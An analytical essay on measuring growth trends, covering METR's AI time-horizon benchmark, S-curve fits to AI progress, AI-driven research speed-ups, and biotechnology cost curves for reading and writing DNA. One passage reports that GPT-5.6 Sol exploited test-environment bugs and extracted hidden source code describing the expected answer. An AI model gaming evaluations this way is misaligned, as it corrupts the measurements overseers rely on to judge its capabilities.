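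A forecaster who doubts that an ECI point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale can still ask when the best public system will pass a particular system's score. Stretching parts of the scale wouldn't change the answer, as long as the scores stayed in the same order. It could change whether growth in the ECI has risen 1.5-fold, because that comparison depends on every point being equal.

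### Running out of hard tasks

Both scales depend on tests that the best AI systems sometimes fail. METR released an enlarged suite on 29 January 2026 with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had completed timed runs on only five of them. By 20 March METR was describing the suite as saturating. On 8 May, 14 weeks after the release, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

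Near the limit, a few tasks or a small change in method can move an estimate by hours. A March note by METR (2026) tries several alternatives on recent systems. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, they give roughly these horizons:

| Change to the method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Count every run on a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
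| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10 to 11 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | Down to about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | About 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |

The third row is the oddest, because better results on easy tasks lower the score. Occasional failures on very short tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task than it would without them.

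The last row reflects how uncertain the task lengths are. METR estimates that 80% of experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since the largest of many noisy measurements tend to be the most exaggerated. METR says that these alternatives mostly stay within its published intervals and that the choice of tasks matters more.

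*How to game the METR plot* shows the same weakness in the 2025 results, which included only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours.

Other critics dispute METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. Such bias matters more for the level of the horizon than for its growth. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with task length would affect the trend. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours and the estimate for GPT-4 were correct,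 the doubling time between them would be 5.2 months instead of 4.5.

Cheating caused a much larger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The system exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

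The highest of these estimates is 24 times the lowest, a difference of four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considered none of them robust. It concluded, partly from other test scores and partly from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems. That is a reasonable way to judge one system, but a forecaster can't then use that conclusion as evidence for the trend.

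Adding longer tasks to a benchmark extends its useful life only briefly. Raising the longest task from 30 hours to 60 lets the benchmark measure one more doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, which takes three to seven months at the rates METR has estimated. Timing four people on each of thirty 60-hour tasks would take 7,200 hours of skilled work, nearly four years for one person.

### Results from real work

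Records of what AI systems do in a workplace avoid some of these problems, because people there keep finding new things for them to do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for running trained models.

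Naam argues that such data discredit the popular charts. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and he says the gap is growing.

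Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long outsiders take, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a factor of ten, gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times remain. At one doubling every four months, AI performance on real work would then trail benchmark performance by seven or eight months.

Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses. METR's equation, fitted to OpenAI's two pairs of figures with the task lengths set at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, so Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth could both be right. The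 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Revenue is one indicator of AI adoption outside the AI companies themselves. Todd's figures show the revenue of leading AI companies growing faster each year. He points out that prices may understate what customers gain, because competition from open-source models keeps them low. But revenue can also grow quickly without any improvement in the technology, as firms make fuller use of existing systems. Growth in total revenue will slow if Anthropic can't keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the total, and Todd's figures don't show whether it can.

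The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes mainly from Anthropic, and the estimates have risen within weeks. According to Zvi, the company's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put Anthropic's pace of progress at 1.5 times the old rate or more. The report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes data on unreleased models, according to Infobae. For well-defined tasks, METR's overall estimate for October 2026 is about double the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but the range is 1.3 to 3, so it doesn't establish a sustained doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

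Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They could still be consistent with a company-wide speed-up of 1.9, since a twelvefold gain on 52% of the work and none on the rest would produce an overall speed-up of about 1.9. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mostly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

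Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up that METR attributes mainly to AI. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would raise its growth rate without raising the field's. METR's finding about computing power covers only training. Companies also spend on experiments, data and staff, and faster growth in any of these could have contributed to the speed-up.

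## A test case: an S-curve fitted to AI task lengths

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the Wharton business school, estimated when growth in AI task lengths began to slow. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. METR's researchers had reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that fits of this kind put the inflection point far in the future.

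Ge, Bastani and Bastani say their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to produce a rigorous forecast. They call their approach an alternative to METR's, not a definitive rebuttal. They repeated the caveat when they published the argument at ICML, a machine-learning conference, although the new title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a much stronger claim. The fit is still worth checking because it implies a specific ceiling and METR has since measured several stronger systems.

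### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The S-curve matched the 15 horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential, so the S-curve typically missed a horizon by about 5 minutes (the square root of 27) and the exponential by about 18.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted their S-curve by minimising squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Scoring both in minutes therefore favours the S-curve. The table shows how much the choice of scale matters, using two invented errors. One curve is double the measured horizon for GPT-4, and the other is 20% too high for GPT-5.

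| AI system | Measured horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 164 minutes | 729 | 0.032 |

Measured in minutes, the small proportional miss on GPT-5 counts 46 times as much as the large one on GPT-4. Measured in logarithms, the miss on GPT-4 counts 15 times as much as the one on GPT-5. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems.

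Logarithms suit this series better, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about half to about twice the estimate. Least squares in minutes treats a 20-minute error as equally likely for every system, including GPT-4, whose horizon is only 4 minutes. But a logarithmic fit gives systems from 2019 as much weight as those from 2025, so a slowdown that affects only the last two or three points may barely change the fitted line.

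The S-curve also has an advantage that doesn't depend on units. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential on the data used to fit them, provided that both minimise the same error. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge both problems. They call the comparison unfair, and note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it and that their models have more parameters than METR's.

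A fairer test scores each curve on later data. Epoch AI did this for eight types of curve, using the logarithm of the time horizon and predicting six months ahead. Across the three measures that sped up, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. None of the eight types has a ceiling, so an S-curve could not have come out best.

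The statistician Jonas Moss did include one. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), he fitted four shapes to METR's task results, letting ability rise in a straight line, along two kinds of upward-bending curve, or along an S-curve. Since a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, Moss's S-curve levels off in logarithms. All four shapes fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed enormously:

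| Shape of the ability curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | None given |

A METR researcher replied under the post that the series goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit all of it best. Moss then added the older systems, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. His power law could have bent either way, and it bent upwards. This is only weak evidence against a gradual slowdown, because the S-curve fitted the same data about as well.

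### The implied ceiling

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the fitted horizon for 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, lists horizons from METR's original task suite of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. o3 was released in April 2025 and Grok 4 in July, so the curve probably passed through about 100 minutes in early June, which gives a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

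METR measured the later systems on its enlarged task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.2 hours. This adjustment favors the S-curve, since o3's horizon rose only about 30% on the new suite. It does not include METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12.

| AI system | Task suite | 50% time horizon | Implied ceiling | Horizon as a multiple of the ceiling |
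|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 5.3 hours | 5.2 hours | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | 12 hours | 5.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Enlarged | At least 16 hours | 5.2 hours | At least 3.1 |

Claude Opus 4.5 would not have been enough to reject the curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives its 95% interval on the original suite as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its true horizon could have been well below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve. Most of METR's alternative estimates for it lie between 7 and 11 hours, and the range that allows for errors in task lengths falls below the ceiling only at its very bottom, 5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the ceiling at least threefold, in a result METR published three months after the paper came out.

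Ge, Bastani and Bastani also suggested that the horizon might grow linearly, by equal amounts in equal times. The later measurements don't support this either. The leading horizon rose by 1.7 hours between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and then by 6.7 hours in the shorter time between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the lowest estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the second gain would be only about 2 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview added at least 4 more hours within months.

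Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart in which the next AI system released does not fall on the fitted curve. Alexander argues that anyone who predicts a levelling-off should give either a model of what drives AI progress or a reason to reject Lindy's law. The single S-curve comes with neither, since its ceiling is taken from the shape of the data. Its bend also fell close to the present, as in the epidemic forecasts.

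The failed 2025 date rules out a ceiling of a few hours, but it provides no evidence about a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours, because the measurements that refuted that date would look the same under either. If the leading horizon is now about 40 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach 100 hours in about five months and 1,000 hours in about 19. A ceiling at either level would require growth to slow before then.

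### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

The paper also contains a more elaborate model, which does describe what drives progress. Ge, Bastani and Bastani split an AI system's capability into base ability, which comes from initial training, and reasoning ability, which comes from later training to work through problems. Each follows an S-curve, and total capability is their product, so the same gain in reasoning raises total capability more in a system with a stronger base.

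They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. They put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. In their model, gains in reasoning kept overall progress fast as growth in base ability slowed. Unlike the single S-curve, the two-part model has growth continuing at nearly METR's pace for a year after June 2025, so the later measurements that refute the single S-curve don't refute the two-part model.

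Ge, Bastani and Bastani support it with a theorem about products of S-curves. They take k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points are a distance α apart:

f(x) = f₁(x) · f₂(x) · … · fₖ(x), where fᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − iα)))

They prove that the product keeps climbing steeply as the components flatten one after another, and levels off only after the last one does. The reason is that the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up. A logistic curve of this kind grows at a rate of 1 − fᵢ, which is close to 1 before its inflection point and close to 0 afterwards, so

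f′/f = (1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + … + (1 − fₖ)

This sum is roughly the number of components that have not yet flattened. The product grows at a rate of about k before the first inflection point, and the rate falls by about 1 each time a component flattens.

The product is only roughly exponential. With five components spaced two units apart, it grows about 11,000-fold over the first two units, then 2,600-fold, 400-fold, 55-fold, 8-fold and 2-fold over successive two-unit intervals. This looks like a take-off that suddenly stops on an ordinary chart, but the curve bends downwards throughout on a logarithmic scale. With many components the bend is slight at first, because the growth rate falls by only 5% when one component in 20 levels off, and noisy data could easily hide it.

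The formula also shows that a product of plain logistic curves can never speed up, because every term in the sum falls over time. Yet Epoch AI found that the time horizon has sped up. That requires at least one component that starts from a floor. For example, a reasoning multiplier that stays near 1 until companies begin training for reasoning, and then rises, adds almost nothing to the growth rate at first and a lot later. Such a multiplier behaves like the arrival of a new technology, which is also how Ge, Bastani and Bastani describe future progress in their model. They expect a plateau unless another breakthrough about as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave the odds of that to experts in the field.

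They acknowledge weaknesses in their model. Nobody has shown that the abilities multiply, and the model leaves out other sources of progress, such as larger training runs before GPT-4 and better training data. Every reasoning model in the data also came out at least six months before the estimated inflection point for reasoning, so the data can't determine the ceiling for reasoning.

### Has reasoning passed its inflection point?

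Ge, Bastani and Bastani calculate that the two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026 and then separate. Only measurements of systems released after that date can test the two-part model, and the gap takes some months to grow. The table illustrates how slowly it grows. It assumes that the leading horizon was 24 hours in June 2026, based on a doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.6, and that base ability had stopped growing by then. It also assumes that the horizon is proportional to the product of base and reasoning ability, and that reasoning ability doubled every four months early on.

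| Date | Exponential | Reasoning S-curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1.0 |
| September 2026 | 40 hours | 30 hours | 1.3 |
| December 2026 | 68 hours | 35 hours | 1.9 |
| June 2027 | 192 hours | 43 hours | 4.5 |

METR's intervals for a single system have often spanned a factor of four or more, so a difference of a third in September 2026 would be undetectable.

The measurements from around that time are also poor. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, close to the predicted date, but the system's cheating made the range of estimates wide enough to contain both columns of the table for a year.

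The best evidence so far is the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task leading systems can complete is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so a horizon of about 40 hours would match the exponential in the table almost exactly.

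The result favours continued growth, but not decisively. The estimate of a working week is a round figure, 30 hours would be within the usual uncertainty, and METR used longer and more open-ended tasks than before. A doubling time fitted across many systems mostly reflects growth before June, so a slowdown in the last few months wouldn't change it much.

Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic covers a period ending four months after the predicted inflection point, but METR measured it on Anthropic's own index instead of time horizons. Naam's figures for OpenAI's agents instead show slow growth from June to October, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted their model to METR's benchmark, not to work inside a company.

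A clear answer should be possible by mid-2027, when the two forecasts in the table differ by more than a factor of four. This will require a suite with enough tasks of 200 hours or more to test the higher forecast, and reliable measurements of how long those tasks take people. If the suite has too few hard tasks, measured horizons will level off even if AI systems keep improving.

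## Measuring growth in biotechnology

The best-known chart in biotechnology shows the cost of reading a human genome, which fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that fall came in the four years after October 2007. The data series behind the chart is no longer updated. Other series track the price of writing DNA, the computing power used to train AI models on biological data, and the number of new medicines. The fastest doubles about every six months, and the slowest is barely growing.

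### Reading DNA

Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* explains how NHGRI, the US genome institute, built the series, which Kris Wetterstrand has long maintained. From 2001, the sequencing centres that NHGRI funded reported what they had spent and how much DNA they had read, at first twice a year and later every quarter. The institute wanted the figures for managing its grants. It calculated a cost per megabase (a million bases, the letters of DNA) and turned that into a cost per genome:

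cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

The human genome has about 3,000 megabases. Sequencing machines read each base several times because a single reading contains errors and gaps, and coverage is the average number of readings per base. NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 until 2007, 10 for one quarter and 30 from April 2008, when newer machines were producing shorter fragments that are harder to piece together.

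The cost per genome is therefore an estimate, and for years the centres mostly sequenced other DNA, such as that of chimpanzees, honeybees and tumours. In October 2005 the formula gave $13.8 million for a human-sized genome. The whole project to sequence the dog genome, which is about as long and was published that year, cost about $30 million.

Measured growth also depends on the choice of unit. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost per megabase fell 26-fold but the cost per genome fell only fivefold, because each genome came to need five times as much sequencing. The table uses the cost per genome.

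| Period | Cost per genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,666 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to April 2015 | $7,666 to $4,211 | 45 months |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | One threefold drop |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 5 years |

DNA sequencing costs fell steeply when a new generation of machines began reading vast numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. The drop in 2015 came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system, which used much the same chemistry but ran many instruments side by side. Costs then stayed flat for about three years before roughly halving in early 2019. Sood and colleagues found a similar pattern in other technologies, with sudden improvements separated by plateaus.

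From January 2012 to May 2022, the cost of sequencing halved about every 32 months, which is slower than Moore's law and slower than the decline before 2008. The average halving time of 14 months for the whole series therefore overstates the recent pace.

Anyone fitting a trend to these figures should check which copy they have, because the table of costs per genome in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's chapter lists costs three rows too late from May 2016 onward. Its last entry is therefore $562 instead of $525. The table of costs per megabase has the right dates. Its figure for May 2016, $0.013, comes to $1,170 for a genome at a coverage of 30, which is close to the $1,176 that the genome table lists for February 2017. The misplaced rows also make the cost falsely appear to triple in early 2016.

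The last few readings are based on very little sequencing. The centres sequenced 1.63 billion megabases in their busiest quarter, which ended in November 2019, but only 2,053,468 megabases, the equivalent of about 23 human genomes, in each of the last two quarters of the series. The identical totals suggest that at least one is an estimate or a copy.

NHGRI had by then finished the large programme that required the reports. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single successor will appear, because many laboratories now buy sequencing from competing companies whose products differ. Machines that read long fragments, for example, cost more per genome but make it easier to assemble a genome from scratch. For the cheaper genomes in NHGRI's series, a computer matches short fragments to an existing reference genome. Our World in Data, which republishes the series, still has no data after 2022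 and has moved its next expected update from August to December 2026.

### From $525 to $100

Sequencing companies have continued to announce lower prices. In February, Element Biosciences (2026) introduced a machine that it says can deliver a high-quality genome for $100. A fall from $525 in May 2022 to $100 in February 2026 would be 2.4 halvings in 45 months, or one every 19 months. That would be about three times as fast as the pace after 2015 and almost exactly as fast as in the early 2000s, so a forecaster could easily mistake it for a new speed-up.

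However, NHGRI's full production cost and the prices companies advertise, such as Illumina's $200 genome, measure different things. NHGRI's figure includes labour, overheads and machines written off over three years, while an advertised price usually covers the supplies for one run. In October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center, which uses the company's machines, describes the $60 as "raw sequencing reagent cost".

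The fewer genomes a laboratory reads, the more the machine adds to the cost of each one. Ultima Genomics lists its larger model at $1.25 million and says it can read 60,000 genomes a year. Spread over three years, as in NHGRI's accounts, that price adds $7 to each genome at full capacity. At 3,000 genomes a year it adds $139, more than twice the cost of the chemicals.

A university's price for its own researchers is closer to NHGRI's definition. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ultima Short Read Sequencing*, members pay $3,242 for each wafer (the silicon disc that holds the DNA during a run), plus $70 to prepare each sample. If a wafer yields about 10 billion fragments of 300 bases, it holds roughly 30 genomes, at about $180 each including preparation. Illumina's (2026) list price is higher, at $395 per genome, but it includes all supplies and analysis, along with extra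 information about how distant stretches of DNA fit together.

The next table starts from NHGRI's $525 each time and treats the Wisconsin price as one for October 2026.

| Latest figure | What it covers | Implied halving time since May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| $60, Ultima Genomics | Sequencing chemicals | 17 months |
| $100, Element Biosciences | A genome, at the vendor's price | 19 months |
| About $180, University of Wisconsin–Madison | Sequencing and sample preparation, at the user's price | 34 months |
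| $395, Illumina | All supplies and analysis, for a more detailed genome | 9 years |

The choice of the last figure changes the answer sixfold. The Wisconsin price gives about the same pace as NHGRI's data since 2012, so it shows no sign of a speed-up. However, that price also depends on the guess about how many genomes fit on a wafer and on any university subsidy.

The $100 price predates 2026. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024) reports that Ultima announced it as a target in 2022, the year of NHGRI's last figure, and launched its machine in early 2024. The fivefold gap between $525 and $100 therefore already existed in 2022, at least as a company's target. Ultima's own prices give a better idea of the recent trend. They fell from $100 at the launch to $60 in October 2026, a rate that would halve them about every three and a half years, or every six years if counted from the 2022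 announcement.

These prices come from one company, cover only part of the work, and span less than three years, so they can't show whether the long-term trend has changed. They also can't extend NHGRI's series, since $60 a genome is $0.0007 per megabase, about a ninth of the institute's last figure.

Competition may affect sequencing prices as much as technology does. In a 2014 post, *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson argued that prices had flattened because Illumina had no serious competitor and so no reason to cut them. He expected no substantial fall until a competitor arrived. Ultima and Element are now trying to compete with Illumina, although Front Line Genomics puts its market share at roughly 80%. A price war can lower prices quickly for a few years without any change in how fast the technology improves.

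### Writing DNA

Biologists order synthetic genes from companies that assemble them from short strands called oligos. Carlson began collecting prices for this work, and for sequencing, in 2000, mostly by telephoning people in the industry. Other writers named his charts "Carlson curves". Here are his figures for gene synthesis, with the halving time since the row above:

| Year | Price per base | Halving time |
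|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $4.00 | |
| 2006 | $1.00 | 18 months |
| 2009 | $0.39 | 26 months |
| 2014 | $0.15 | 44 months |
| 2017 | $0.02 | 12 months |

Until 2014, the price curve looked much like an S-curve starting to flatten, with each halving taking longer than the one before. The figures for 2016 and 2017 suggest that prices suddenly began falling faster, but prices in 2026 don't support this. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) lists the prices four suppliers advertised on their websites in August, which ranged from $0.07 a base at Twist Bioscience to $0.15 at Bio Basic and GenScript, with a median of $0.11. In January, Elegen cut its list prices to as little as $0.07.

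The two sources probably measured different prices, which would explain why the lowest price appears to have risen 3.5-fold in nine years. Carlson used surveys and interviews, which can pick up discounts on large orders, while BioBricks used the public prices of particular services. If the comparison starts instead from Carlson's $0.15 for 2014, the lowest advertised price has halved once in about 11 years. If it had kept halving every 28 months, as it did on average from 2003 to 2014, a base would now cost less than half a cent.

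Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) similarly calls improvements in commercial gene synthesis "modest over the past decade". The price per base does not reflect some improvements in quality. Elegen charges $0.07 per base for purified DNA up to 7,000 bases long, which the company says used to cost more than unpurified fragments. Ansa Biotechnologies now makes pieces of up to 50,000 bases, long enough for several genes. Customers who need one long, accurate piece have gained more since 2014 than those who need many short ones.

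The oligos have become cheaper even more slowly. The price of those made by the standard method, in columns, fell from $0.15 a base in 2003 to $0.05 in 2017, halving about every nine years. Carlson explained in 2014 that labour, rent and equipment made up most of the cost of an oligo, so cheaper ingredients would hardly lower it. Companies can also make oligos in tiny volumes on chips, and people in the industry put the price anywhere between $0.00001 and $0.001 a base. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson says that these prices are hard to pin down, and a hundredfold range is too wide to measure a trend.

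### Why DNA need not follow Moore's law

Carlson's main reason is economic. Better electronic devices have needed more transistors, so demand for transistors kept growing and manufacturers could pay for the next generation of chips. A biotechnology company needs only one correct copy of a gene, which living cells can use to make billions of dollars' worth of a product. The company orders more DNA while it tests designs, but it stops ordering that gene once it has chosen a design.

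The price per base fell about as fast as demand grew, so by Carlson's estimate the DNA synthesis industry's total revenue barely rose in a decade. Many suppliers went bankrupt or merged. Some sold DNA below cost to attract other business, so prices can rise when those companies give up or fail. Carlson notes that his curves don't imply that prices must keep falling, and that Moore's law depended on the chip industry planning for it.

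He thinks that storing computer data in DNA could change this, because customers would then pay for every base they wrote. Stanford's review describes a possible successor to current technology, a method from Shanghai that writes over 500 billion strands per square centimetre, 10,000 times the current density. So far it is a laboratory result. A new growth curve in DNA writing would require both a successor and a market large enough to pay for it.

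Cheaper DNA would also leave most research costs unchanged. Carlson pointed out in 2014 that researchers spend most of their money on putting new DNA into an organism and testing what it does, so he expected no great surge in DNA orders until those steps became cheaper too.

### A thousandfold fall that did not happen

Carlson's table has an error in its sequencing prices, which it lists as $0.0000016 a base in 2014 and $0.0000000016 in 2015. A thousandfold fall in one year would mean the price halved every five weeks, far faster than anything in NHGRI's data.

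Carlson's 2014 figure works out to $4,800 for a genome of 3 billion bases, close to NHGRI's cost of $4,920 in April of that year. His 2015 figure works out to $4.80, but NHGRI's cost had fallen only about fourfold by October 2015, to $1,245. Carlson may have switched from the price of a finished genome to the price of raw data, which covers each base 30 times. Even then, his 2015 figure would put a genome at $144, and NHGRI's cost was still higher than that seven years later.

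The most likely explanation is an exponent error, repeated for 2016 and 2017. Carlson recommends using NHGRI's data for sequencing instead of his own. But his 2025 update takes its latest prices from Ultima's first machine, so the newest part of his curve has the same mismatch as between $525 and $100.

### AI models trained on biological data

Biologists now train AI models on the sequences and shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in cells. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov expanded Epoch AI's database of these models to more than 360 entries. They found that the computing power used to train the models rose quickly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly.

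Epoch AI later separated the data into two groups. Protein language models, such as ESM, learn general patterns from huge numbers of sequences. Specialised models, such as AlphaFold, predict one property, like a protein's shape. The largest protein language models use about ten times as much computing power as the largest specialised ones, so a trend that combines the two groups could change only because developers released more of one kind.

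For each group, Epoch AI kept the models that ranked among the four largest when they came out, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. It then fitted two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, trying every possible month for the join, and compared the result with a single line:

| | Protein language models | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Break date | May 2021 | May 2022 |
| 90% interval for the break | December 2020 to October 2022 | January 2020 to November 2022 |
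| Growth per year since the break | 3.7× | 2.2× |
| 90% interval for growth | 2.0× to 6.0× | 1.1× to 7.4× |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 11 months |

Both groups are still growing quickly, but the slowdown is less certain than it looks on the chart. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to choose between fitting one line and two. Two lines scored better on the actual data, though only slightly for the language models. One line scored better in at least 5% of 1,000 random resamples of the data for each group. The growth rate for specialised models also rises from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold a year if the analysis includes the ten largest models instead of the four largest.

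Epoch AI published a bigger survey in 2026, covering 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its database lists more than three times as many biological models as the earlier one, but this doesn't measure growth because the two were compiled differently. Epoch AI used language models to sift roughly 34,000 papers for the newer database, and staff looked closely at only 72 of the resulting entries. People compiled the earlier database through a narrower search.

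The survey focuses less on computing power because Epoch AI now thinks the amount and quality of data limit these models more. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, appears in the training data of 159 models, more than any other source. Scientists determined its structures over decades of slow experiments, and more computing power does not produce more of them. One in five of the models is also adapted from an existing one, most often a version of ESM-2, and adapting a model takes far less computation than training one from scratch.

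The largest training runs for biology still use about a hundredth of the computing power of those for leading general AI models. At their growth rate of 3.7-fold a year, they would take three and a half years to reach the size of today's largest general runs. Money is therefore not the first limit they will reach, and if growth in computing power slows, it could be because developers no longer think extra computation is worth buying.

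A forecaster would prefer to measure what the models can do. Stanford's review reports that 16% of the antibodies designed by Chai-2, an AI model released in 2025, worked when tested, against fewer than 1% of candidates in ordinary laboratory screening. The result is impressive, but it covers one system and one kind of task, and calculating a growth rate would require the same test on successive models. The review also reports that laboratories can't test designs as fast as models now produce them.

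### New medicines

Medicines are the output that most people care about, and for sixty years new ones became more expensive to develop. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

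The tools of drug research improved over the same period. Sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing a chemical against a target fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. The paper suggests four reasons why this did not help. Each new drug has to be better than the cheap older ones. Regulators become more cautious after every safety scandal. Companies tend to add people and money whenever they can. They also overestimate how much large-scale laboratory screening improves a drug's chances of working in patients.

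*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that the decline in drug R&D productivity stopped around 2010 and that productivity then began to rise. The explanations it considers include better genetic evidence about which targets matter in a disease. If the reversal is real, it began well before the recent wave of AI and mostly for other reasons.

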